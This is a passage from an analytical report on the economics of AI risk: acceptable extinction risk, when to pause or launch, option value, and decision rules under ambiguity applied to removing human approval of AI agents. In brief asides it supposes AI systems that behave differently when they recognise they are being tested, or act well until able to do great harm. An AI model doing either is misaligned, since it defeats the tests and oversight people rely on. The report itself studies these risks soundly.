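A single cut-off for humanity leaves out how much the acceptable risk varies with a person's consumption. In Jones's simple model with *γ* = 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to an average American, 13 to someone who consumes twice as much, and 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the average American should run the AI for 4.5 years, but the richer person should never start. At a 2 percent annual risk, the average American shouldn't start either, but the poorer person should.

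These differences could make people in poor countries more willing to accept the risk, provided the growth reaches them. The formula can't show how much more willing, because it gives life no value when consumption is below about $5,700 a year, and many people live on less and plainly value their lives.

Age matters for similar reasons. If success would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 67 percent, and someone with 60 years left only at a risk below 25 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Many old people might accept less risk for their grandchildren's sake, but he points out that young people care about their parents and grandparents too, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

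Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, which would favour taking more risk sooner. He rejects the view that people gain little from living beyond about 70, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value another year of life, but little evidence of how much anyone would value a thousandth year of life.

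The people who decide may not resemble any of these groups. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice, and judge from these people's public behaviour that they are unusually willing to take existential risks. Jones's model implies that very rich people should be more careful than average, since they have less to gain from growth. But their temperament, or the prospect of power, could easily outweigh that reason for caution.

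### How much of the benefit depends on autonomy

Jones and Bostrom mainly compare a world with advanced AI to a world without it. A company deciding whether to supervise its AI systems less closely faces a narrower choice, because closely supervised systems would already provide some of the benefits.

Suppose closely supervised AI would raise growth to 8 percent, and removing the supervision would raise it to 10 percent. In Jones's second model with *γ* = 2, removing it would raise welfare only from 340 to 341.7. The highest extra risk worth taking to do so would be about 0.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for having AI at all. If AI also halved the death rate, with or without supervision, these limits would be 0.4 percent and 29 percent. The 0.4 percent limit would be higher if supervision delayed the medical advances, because people would die while they waited.

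## When is it better to wait?

The calculations so far mostly compare launching an advanced AI system now with never launching it, but a developer or government could also wait. Waiting helps if the risk falls in the meantime, or if people learn something that would change the decision. But during the delay, people keep dying of causes that a successful launch might have prevented.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

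In Bostrom's model, people alive today die at a constant rate $m_0$ before launch. A successful launch cuts that rate to a much lower $m_1$, so people live for another $1/m_1$ years on average. A failed launch kills everyone. The chance of failure, $p$, falls at a proportional rate $r$ as safety research advances.

Suppose the developer waits for a short time $\Delta t$. The chance of failure falls by $rp\,\Delta t$, which is worth $rp\,\Delta t/m_1$ years of life per person, and people also live through the wait itself, which adds $\Delta t$. But a share $m_0\,\Delta t$ of them die before the launch and lose their chance to benefit, at a cost of $m_0\,\Delta t\,(1-p)/m_1$. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

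$$\frac{rp}{m_1} + 1 > \frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

The developer should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to the right-hand side. If the risk starts at $p_0$, that takes

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

years, which matches the formula in Bostrom's appendix. If the risk never falls, $r$ is zero and the rule gives 97 percent, the same as his go/no-go cut-off.

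With $m_0$ = 1/40, $m_1$ = 1/1,400 and $r$ = 20 percent a year, the developer should launch when the risk reaches about 11 percent. If the risk starts at 30 percent, the wait is about five years.

| Rate at which risk falls | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 30% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 5% a year | 32% | None | 18 years |
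| 10% a year | 19% | 4.3 years | 14 years |
| 20% a year | 11% | 5.1 years | 10 years |
| 50% a year | 5% | 3.7 years | 5.7 years |

These rates are continuous, so a rate of 20 percent removes about 18 percent of the risk in a year. The longest waits come at intermediate rates, because waiting achieves little when safety research is very slow, and the work is soon done when it is very fast.

Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant rate of 2.5 percent a year gives people an average of 40 years left, but it also means that about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, because most people alive today are likely to die decades from now. Only deaths during the wait matter in the derivation, so $m_0$ should be the death rate at the time. If that rate is 0.8 percent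 now and rises to about 1 percent as today's population ages, the developer should launch after roughly ten years, at a risk of about 4 percent. As a rule of thumb, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

The quality of life after launch matters less than one might expect. With Bostrom's original death rate and $r$ = 20 percent, discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the five-year wait to 5.7 years. If life after launch were also twice as good, the wait would shrink to 3.3 years. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the developer should still wait about 20 months, until the risk fell to 22 percent. A better life after launch gives people more reason to want to live to see it, but also more reason to make sure the launch succeeds.

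### Counting only humanity's survival

Bostrom also describes a model by Binder (2021), which weighs the risk from launching against the background risk that humanity goes extinct from other causes while it waits. Individual deaths don't count. If the background hazard is $\lambda$ a year, each year of waiting costs a share $\lambda$ of humanity's chance of success, and the developer should launch when

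$$p = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + r}.$$

This is Bostrom's rule with extinction in place of ordinary deaths and no deaths after a successful launch. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and the same 20 percent rate of safety progress, the developer should launch once the risk has fallen to about 0.5 percent. If the risk starts at 30 percent, the wait is about 20 years.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance humanity survives | Average years left for people alive now (Bostrom's assumptions) |
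|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 70% | 980 |
| After 5 years | 11% | 89% | 1,100 |
| After 20 years | 0.5% | 97% | 860 |

The 20-year wait is best for humanity's survival but worse than launching now for the life expectancy of people alive today. At the current death rate, more than 1.2 billion people would die during the wait. The two rules are applied to the same facts about AI and differ only in whose losses count, but launching at 30 percent is unacceptable under either.

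*AI pause can be the best course of action* disagrees more sharply with Bostrom when the starting risk is low. It argues that pausing can be right even at a 5 percent risk, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues. If only humanity's survival counts, pausing at that level is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than about 2 percent a year. Under Bostrom's rule, the risk would have to fall by 46 percent a year, or 14 percent with the actual death rate. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, so Bostrom's rule doesn't settle whether to pause at a 5 percent starting risk.

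### Pausing just before launch

Safety research probably won't reduce the risk at a steady rate. Until a dangerous system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they can test the real system and use it to help with their work. The burst might last for weeks or months, with about a year of fairly fast progress after it and then diminishing returns. In his models, it is often best to build the system and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. In some scenarios, it is even best to speed up development so that the faster safety progress starts sooner.

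The weakness of this plan is that a finished system may be dangerous before anyone deploys it. In Bostrom's models, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, but the break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were testing their AI systems. Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that a pause would also be politically harder to arrange once AI reaches human level than it is now. That seems plausible, since companies and governments would have more to lose by stopping, and a rival could gain more from a few months' lead.

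Medical progress would make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom calculates that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a 10-year wait does now.

Tests can also change the best launch date. In one of Bostrom's models, a new system has one of seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent. A developer who commits to a launch date in advance can't use this information. The tests are good at identifying terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk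 from a 20 percent one. A pass is even weaker evidence if the system can recognise that it is being tested.

### Choices that can't be undone

Information is worth waiting for only if it could change what people do. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the best policy depends on whether people can reverse the decision and whether they have to use the technology to discover its harms.

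Suppose using an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 20 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 in both. The expected gain per period is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. If people can stop using the system, and full use in the first period would reveal any harm, they should start at once. They gain 0.2 on average in the first period. In the second, they continue only if the system is safe, so their expected gain is 0.8, which brings the total to 1.0.

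If people can't stop using the system later, starting at once gives only 0.4 over the two periods. If researchers could discover the harm in a laboratory during the first period, without anyone using the system, waiting would give 0.8, so the option value is 0.4.

The hardest case is when people can't stop using a system once they adopt it, and only real use reveals the harm. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm equals the share of possible uses in which people adopt the system. With these numbers, the best policy is to adopt the system in two-thirds of those uses at first, for an expected gain of 0.47. A smaller trial would be less likely to reveal the harm, and a larger one would commit people to more damage.

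A trial that people can stop may be worthwhile even if they expect to lose from it at first. If the chance of harm were 30 percent, they would lose 0.2 on average in the first period, but the option to continue with a safe system would be worth 0.7.

There is a case for trying out more autonomy where a company can withdraw it and repair any damage. A company can narrow an agent's permissions after it makes mistakes, but it can't recall a leaked password or a model whose weights the public has downloaded. Companies also learn little from trials of a system that behaves well until it has the means to do great harm, and if that harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to use what the failure showed.

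*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies option value to a whole economy. A new technology raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Society learns with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the paper's example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 percent, and if it is, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. If none has appeared after 20 years, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

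In one model, each sector has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back to the old technology, and damage runs from one to five times the sector's output. The best policy in this model is to adopt the new technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects them.

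These dates depend heavily on the assumption that society learns without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Their finding that companies would adopt too quickly depends less on the dates, because it follows from companies bearing only part of the damage.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

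A regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates, and the company may gain more from success or lose less from disaster than everyone else. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that still works in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much its interests differ from society's in these ways. They allow for learning both from use and over time, and assume that nobody can reverse an increase in the technology's scale.

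One proposed answer is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology in each period using only its own information, and forbids the company to go further. It recalculates the limit as new evidence arrives. The company can always expand more slowly without penalty.

The policy works because the company is more eager to expand than society is. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. If it has learned something reassuring, society loses some benefits because of the cap, but the result is no worse on average than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has finitely many possible levels, this is the only time-consistent policy with that guarantee, meaning the only one that the regulator never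 has a reason to replace with a better one later.

The proof assumes a regulator can measure the technology's scale, enforce the cap perfectly and put a probability on the danger. It also treats developers as a single company. Still, it gives a reason to prefer a cap that responds to evidence over a pause of fixed length, which could end just as test results were getting worse.

### Paying for the risk to fall faster

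The rate $r$ depends partly on how much people spend on safety. If the risk started at 30 percent and extra spending raised $r$ from 20 to 50 percent a year, the wait under Bostrom's rule would fall from 5.1 to 3.7 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 11 to 5 percent.

Jones estimates how much it would be worth spending to reduce the extinction risk from AI. In his central case, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would reduce the risk only to 0.75 percent. Because these numbers are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0 and 2 percent. Counting only people alive today, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 percent, typically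 because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When the range for the initial risk was widened to between 0 and 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

The 65 percent depends on ranges Jones chose himself, so it isn't the probability that such spending would be worthwhile. The least certain input is how much risk each extra dollar removes. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect spent 4 percent of GDP to reduce a 0.3 percent risk of death from Covid-19.

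Houlden added pauses to Jones's earlier model of growth and extinction risk, and at first found that pausing was worthwhile only under fairly narrow conditions. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error had made the code stop at a locally best answer instead of finding the best one overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed, so the first results are not good evidence that pausing is rarely worthwhile.

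### Would a pause ever end?

All of these calculations assume that the developer launches when the wait ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance society would impose an indefinite ban, and compares it to the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. Bostrom suggests two ways a delay could become indefinite without anyone intending it. People might put off the launch each time the date arrived. Or the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and then hand over to a new generation with the same preference.

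A pause can be worthwhile even if it might become permanent. In the example with a 30 percent starting risk, a five-year pause raises average life expectancy from 980 to about 1,100 years, while a permanent ban leaves it at 40. The pause is still worthwhile if the chance that it never ends is below about 12 percent. If we count only humanity's survival, a 20-year pause is worthwhile if that chance is below about 28 percent, even if we treat a permanent ban as a total loss.

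Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, thinks permanent stagnation is unlikely. The comparison with cloning seems weak, because few companies or armies have much to gain from cloning people, while many would gain from better AI. Bostrom also expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A body that could enforce a long pause everywhere could also keep extending it.

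A pause could also end on time but achieve little. At a starting risk of 30 percent, Bostrom's rule favours launching at once if the risk would fall by less than about 6 percent a year. Progress could be that slow if the pause's rules produced paperwork instead of research. The risk could rise if development moved to less careful developers or to secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. *AI pause can be the best course of action* accepts that such side effects deserve discussion, but argues that critics should judge the best pause that is realistically achievable, not one that makes no attempt to avoid the side effects.

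Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, far shorter than the waits of 5 to 20 years in these examples.

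## How should one decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

The rules for deciding whether to launch or wait require a probability of failure, but informed people's estimates of that probability for AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more. When a decision-maker knows what could happen but not how likely it is, economists call the situation ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. There are several rules for choosing under ambiguity, and they sometimes lead to different choices.

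### One decision and a fifty-fold range

Suppose a company that runs a power grid is deciding whether to let AI agents repair security flaws in its software without a person approving each repair. If the agents succeed, the company gains $10 million, and if they fail, it loses $1 billion. Continuing to require approval brings no gain and, for now, no risk. Experts agree only that the probability of failure, *p*, is between 0.1 and 5 percent.

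In millions of dollars, the expected value of expanding the agents' autonomy is

$$10(1-p) - 1000p = 10 - 1010p.$$

This breaks even when *p* is 0.99 percent. It is +8.99 at the bottom of the range and −40.5 at the top.

The company could average over the range. If it treats every value between 0.1 and 5 percent as equally likely, the average is 2.55 percent and expanding loses 15.8. If it treats every doubling of the probability as equally likely, the average is 1.25 percent and expanding loses 2.7. It should keep approval in both cases. In the second case, though, the median is only 0.71 percent, which would make expanding seem worthwhile. The expected loss depends on the average, so a survey's median answer can be misleading when a minority of respondents give much higher numbers.

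A more demanding approach is to act only on comparisons that hold across the whole range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing one option over another "objectively rational" only if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high under every probability considered. Neither of the company's options meets this standard, so the rule doesn't rank them. The economist Truman Bewley, whose model this follows, added that people in this position stay with what they already do. The company would then keep requiring approval if it already does, but would leave the agents unsupervised if they already work that way.

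### Judging by the worst probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that always gives an answer. For each option *f*, we work out the expected utility under every probability distribution *P* in the plausible set *C*, and keep only the lowest:

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\,dP.$$

The best option is the one with the highest *J*. Expanding scores −40.5 and keeping approval scores 0, so the company should keep approval.

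The rule fits a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because if red is less likely than one half in the second urn, black must be more likely. Someone who judges each bet by its least favourable mixture will avoid the second urn for both colours. People still dispute whether this preference is rational.

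The main drawback of this rule is that it uses only one end of the range. If the gain from expanding were $50 million, expanding would be worth $48.95 million at the bottom of the range and lose only $2.5 million at the top, but the company should still keep approval under the rule. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that maxmin decisions are often too conservative.

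Leonid Hurwicz suggested judging each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected values. With the original $10 million gain, the company should expand if it gives the worst case a weight below 18 percent. The evidence doesn't determine that weight, so two companies with the same evidence could reach opposite answers.

### Judging by regret

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines an action's regret as how far it falls short of the best action in a given state of the world. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. Expanding is 40.5 worse than keeping approval if *p* is 5 percent, while keeping approval is 8.99 worse than expanding if *p* is 0.1 percent. By this rule, the company should keep approval, since 8.99 is the smaller of the two regrets.

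People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maxmin, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that they give the same choice only in special cases. With a gain of $50 million, the largest regret is $2.5 million for expanding and $48.95 million for keeping approval, so under minimax regret the company should expand. When there are two options and the payoff is linear in *p*, as here, minimax regret gives the same choice as expected value calculated at the midpoint of the range for *p*.

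Minimax regret can also favour a partial step. If the company expands autonomy for 18 percent of repairs, its largest regret is about 7.4 at either end of the range, less than the 8.99 from requiring approval for every repair. This works only if the possible loss shrinks in proportion to the share of repairs. If one unsupervised agent could bring down the whole grid, even a small trial would carry much of the danger while bringing few of the benefits.

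A more serious problem is that an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose the agents could also rewrite the grid's entire control system, which would gain $60 million if it went well and lose $10 billion if it failed, with the same *p*. This option is worth $49.94 million at the lowest *p* in the range and −$443 million at the highest. It would be a terrible choice, but adding it raises the largest regret from keeping approval to $49.94 million. The largest regret from expanding is then $40.95 million, so by this rule the company should expand. A manager who wanted approval for the ordinary expansion could get it by adding the reckless plan to the list.

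The rule has already been useful in climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 model structures from published work and ranked policies by their largest regret across possible futures. A regulator could do the same with rival models of AI risk, though far fewer exist.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) changes how a decision-maker uses a probability. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability *q* of getting it:

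$$\text{REU} = u_{\text{worst}} + r(q)\,(u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}).$$

If *r*(*q*) = *q*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might instead use *r*(*q*) = *q*², which lowers the break-even chance of failure in the power-grid example from 0.99 to 0.50 percent.

This rule can justify more caution than expected value does, but the company still needs a probability to put into the formula. Someone who follows the rule may also sometimes prefer not to receive free information. Buchak accepts this consequence, but it would be a drawback for a company deciding whether to run another safety test.

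### When holding back is risky too

The example has so far assumed that keeping approval carries no risk, but attackers might exploit a flaw while its repair waits for approval. Suppose this would also cause $1 billion of damage. Keeping approval then has an expected value of −$20 million if the chance of such an attack is 2 percent, and −$50 million if it is 5 percent.

| Rule | Keeping approval is safe | 2% chance of disaster with approval | 5% chance of disaster with approval |
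|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with *p* = 2.55% | Keep approval | Expand | Expand |
| Better at every probability | No ranking | No ranking | Expand |
| Maxmin | Keep approval | Keep approval | Expand |
| Minimax regret | Keep approval | Expand | Expand |
| Buchak's rule, with *r*(*q*) = *q*² and *p* = 2.55% | Keep approval | Keep approval, narrowly | Expand |

The choice of rule matters in the middle column. Keeping approval is better if *p* is 5 percent (−20 against −40.5) but much worse if *p* is 0.1 percent (−20 against +8.99). Maxmin uses only the first comparison, while minimax regret uses both.

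Maxmin's recommendation can also depend on whether the company measures total outcomes or changes from current practice. Suppose nobody knows the risk of keeping approval either, except that it is between 0 and 5 percent. Measured by total outcomes, the worst case is −40.5 for expanding and −50 for keeping approval, so maxmin favours expanding. But many risk assessments measure only the change from current practice, and here maxmin then favours whatever the company is already doing. If the company now requires approval, the worst possible change from expanding is −40.5, which occurs if approval was safe. Making no change scores 0, so the company keeps approval. If the agents already work unsupervised, the worst possible change from restoring approval is −58.99, so the company leaves them unsupervised.

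Minimax regret doesn't have this problem, because regret is already a difference between options. The largest regret is 40.5 for expanding and 58.99 for keeping approval, whichever of the two is current practice. Expected value is also unaffected. A company that uses maxmin should therefore compare total outcomes and include the disasters that could happen if it changes nothing.

### The precautionary principle

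Governments have often dealt with uncertain harm through the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two of its best-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect.

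The Rio version is hard to object to, and the legal scholar Sunstein finds weak versions like it sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). The Rio version rules out one bad argument against taking precautions, but the power company can't use it to decide how much risk to accept. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein rejects these in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because inaction also creates risks, so they forbid it too and lead "in no directions at all."

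The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes a passage that applies his objection to a rule against any action with a 1 percent chance of significant harm. In the power-grid example, such a rule forbids expanding if *p* might be 5 percent. It also forbids keeping approval if that carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. People who find the strong principle helpful are probably treating the status quo as safe.

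Sunstein proposes narrower principles instead. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. He also recommends special precautions against worst-case catastrophes, for which *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay measures whose costs are immediate and whose benefits come much later, and regulators may be unable to assign probabilities.

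The first two of these are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on the result, and only the last is a reason to depart from it. Sunstein's catastrophic principle is easier to apply than the strong version, provided regulators look for catastrophes on both sides. The Volokh reviewer agrees with Sunstein's criticism of the broad principle but thinks his replacements seem somewhat ad hoc.

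### Losses without a known limit

The power company can lose at most $1 billion. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers what happens when nobody can put a limit on the loss. Its main example is climate change, but it also lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes.

How much people should give up today for a little extra consumption in the future depends on the average value of that extra consumption across all possible outcomes. With a risk aversion of 2, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/*C*², where *C* is future consumption relative to today. If the logarithm of *C* follows a bell curve whose spread is known, extreme falls in consumption are rare enough that the average of 1/*C*² is finite.

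But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it might be larger than they think. Allowing for this gives the bell curve fatter tails, so the probability of a fall shrinks much more slowly as the fall gets larger. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a fall in log consumption is proportional to the size of the fall raised to the power −20. A hundredfold fall in consumption is then about a million times less likely than a tenfold fall. Each tenfold fall makes a dollar only 100 times more valuable, so the hundredfold fall adds much less to the average value of a dollar. But a fall by a factor of 10^11 is only about 7 times less likely than a fall by a factor of 10^10, so it adds about 15 times as much, and the average grows without limit as larger falls are included.

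Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount of data makes the average converge. He therefore sets a floor on consumption, below which people die, based on how much they would pay to avoid ruin. If that amount is 100 times a person's consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption, and a dollar there is worth 10,000 times as much as now. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 percent and a dollar is worth a million times as much. The floor makes the average finite, but the result depends heavily on how much people would pay to avoid ruin, which nobody knows. Weitzman thinks the problem goes away only when there is strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited.

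Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that fat tails aren't enough. Suppose that the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to $c^k$ and the value of an extra dollar is $c^{-\alpha}$. The average then depends on

$$\int_0 c^{\,k-\alpha}\,dc,$$

which is finite only if α is less than *k* + 1. The theorem therefore needs a sufficiently fat tail (a low *k*) together with sufficiently high risk aversion (a high α). Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With an exponent of 3, close to his estimates, he finds that risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which seems higher than people normally show.

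That is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but much weaker evidence about AI, since no country in the data could have recorded human extinction. His point about policy applies better to AI. The dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be, but it doesn't compare policies. An asteroid that nobody can deflect would make every policy equally bad, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them. The decision about AI should depend on how much a particular grant of autonomy changes the chance of the worst outcomes.

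In the original paper, Weitzman asked whether his principle would freeze all progress if people took it too literally, and admitted that he didn't know the full answer. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

Infinite values can also justify recklessness. In some of Growiec and Prettner's cases, future welfare is infinite with advanced AI but finite without it, so a planner should build it unless it is certain to cause immediate extinction. In others, welfare is infinite even without AI, so the planner should never accept extinction at any finite date. The choice depends on the assumptions about growth, discounting and risk aversion, and hardly at all on the probability of disaster.

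### Very small probabilities

Nordhaus uses an asteroid to show what is wrong with assuming that losses can be unlimited. If deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the utility function that leads to the dismal theorem implies that humanity should pay, even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Philosophers call such results fanaticism. In a well-known version, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If there is no limit on how good a reward can be, the stranger can always promise enough to outweigh your doubts.

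One solution is to treat the worst outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, as Nordhaus suggests. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, losing all of them costs $80 quadrillion. Removing a 1-in-10-billion chance of that loss is worth $8 million, far less than $10 trillion. Counting future generations would raise the value, but it would stay finite if the number of future people were finite.

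Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought such a man would treat as zero. This approach has some merit, because nobody can investigate every remote possibility, and when a probability is tiny, people often can't tell whether acting would raise or lower it.

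Weitzman objects that a probability shouldn't be set to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. A threshold also gives different answers depending on how a decision is divided up. A 1-in-100-million chance of disaster per action is far below Buffon's threshold, but over ten million actions the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10 percent. A company that used a threshold would have to apply it to its whole deployment, and a regulator would have to add up the risk from every company's deployments.

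Most published estimates of AI risk are too high to dismiss as negligible. Even the sceptics' median of 0.12 percent in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project is twelve times Buffon's threshold of 0.01 percent for ignoring a risk. The charge of fanaticism is more serious against someone who justifies a policy by a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^30 future people.

### Robust methods applied to AI

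Experts' disagreement about AI is the opening example in Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, though the applications it works out are in treatment choice, finance and macroeconomics. The paper considers a planner who must choose a policy for people with different beliefs and values, and who worries that all of their models are somewhat wrong. The planner imagines an adversary who shifts the probabilities in the most harmful direction, but pays a penalty for moving them away from the plausible models:

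$$V(f) = \min_{p}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q) \Big\}.$$

Here *p* and *q* are whole probability distributions, *Q* is the set of plausible models and *R*, the relative entropy, measures how far *p* is from *q*. A lower λ means the planner is more worried about error. As λ goes to infinity, the rule becomes maxmin.

In the power-grid example, suppose the only plausible model gives a 0.5 percent chance of failure, so expanding has an expected value of +4.95. If λ is 1,000, the adversary raises the chance of failure to 1.4 percent, and expanding is worth +1.3 once the penalty is added back. If λ is 500, the adversary raises the chance to 3.7 percent, and expanding is worth −6.1. The rule gives definite advice only after someone has chosen λ.

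Mudekereza's main result is that such a planner, when free to choose among the experts' beliefs, adopts one expert's beliefs and never blends them. The planner selects the beliefs under which the best available policy produces the most welfare. The power company would therefore believe the expert who says 0.1 percent, since expanding looks valuable at that figure, while at 5 percent the company's best option is worth zero. This is close to wishful thinking, so the result is more useful as a warning about this way of choosing experts than as advice on AI.

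Blending becomes possible under a different condition, which limits the planner to beliefs that people share. It works only if people have different values and the probabilities they find plausible overlap at least partly. Without any overlap, one person's beliefs and values determine every decision. The worried and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project never came close to agreeing, so they may have no overlap.

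Other work applies similar methods to AI agents. In *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), an institution first sets limits on tail risk and rule violations, then picks the best policy that meets them. In its test, a policy of referring uncertain cases to a person met the limits, while a policy of acting autonomously broke them despite a slightly higher average reward. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the worst case for fleets of financial agents by letting an adversary make harmful jumps more frequent and more severe. Its numbers are illustrative, so they don't measure the danger in a real market.

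All of these methods start from a list of possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI also involves "radical uncertainty", where people can't conceive of every relevant event. No rule can give the right weight to a failure that nobody has thought of. This is a reason to leave a margin below any calculated limit and to prefer reversible steps.

### How much evidence would change the answer

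Of these rules, minimax regret seems the most usable when the range is wide. It always ranks the options, doesn't depend on which one is the status quo, and uses both ends of the range. The company should settle the list of serious options beforehand, so that nobody can change the answer by adding a reckless one. Expected value is simpler if people can defend an average. Maxmin suits cases where the worst outcome is intolerable and the alternative is known to be safe.

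If keeping approval is safe, none of the rules in the table favours expanding, so the company doesn't need to choose between them. To justify expanding, it needs evidence that lowers the top of the range. The top would have to fall from 5 percent to below 0.99 percent under maxmin, or to below 1.88 percent under minimax regret if the bottom stays at 0.1 percent. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 300 trials without a failure for maxmin and about 160 for minimax regret, if the trials are independent and resemble real use.

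Those numbers are manageable because the possible loss is only 100 times the gain. If it were a million times the gain, the company would need about three million clean trials under maxmin, or about one and a half million under minimax regret with the bottom of the range at zero.

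## What numerical limits do other industries use, and which have been proposed for AI?

The company in the power-grid example found its own limit by comparing its possible gains and losses, but airlines and nuclear operators usually can't do this. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and find that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies must then prove they are safe enough. Some researchers want similar limits for AI, and a few have proposed numbers.

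### One in a billion per flight-hour

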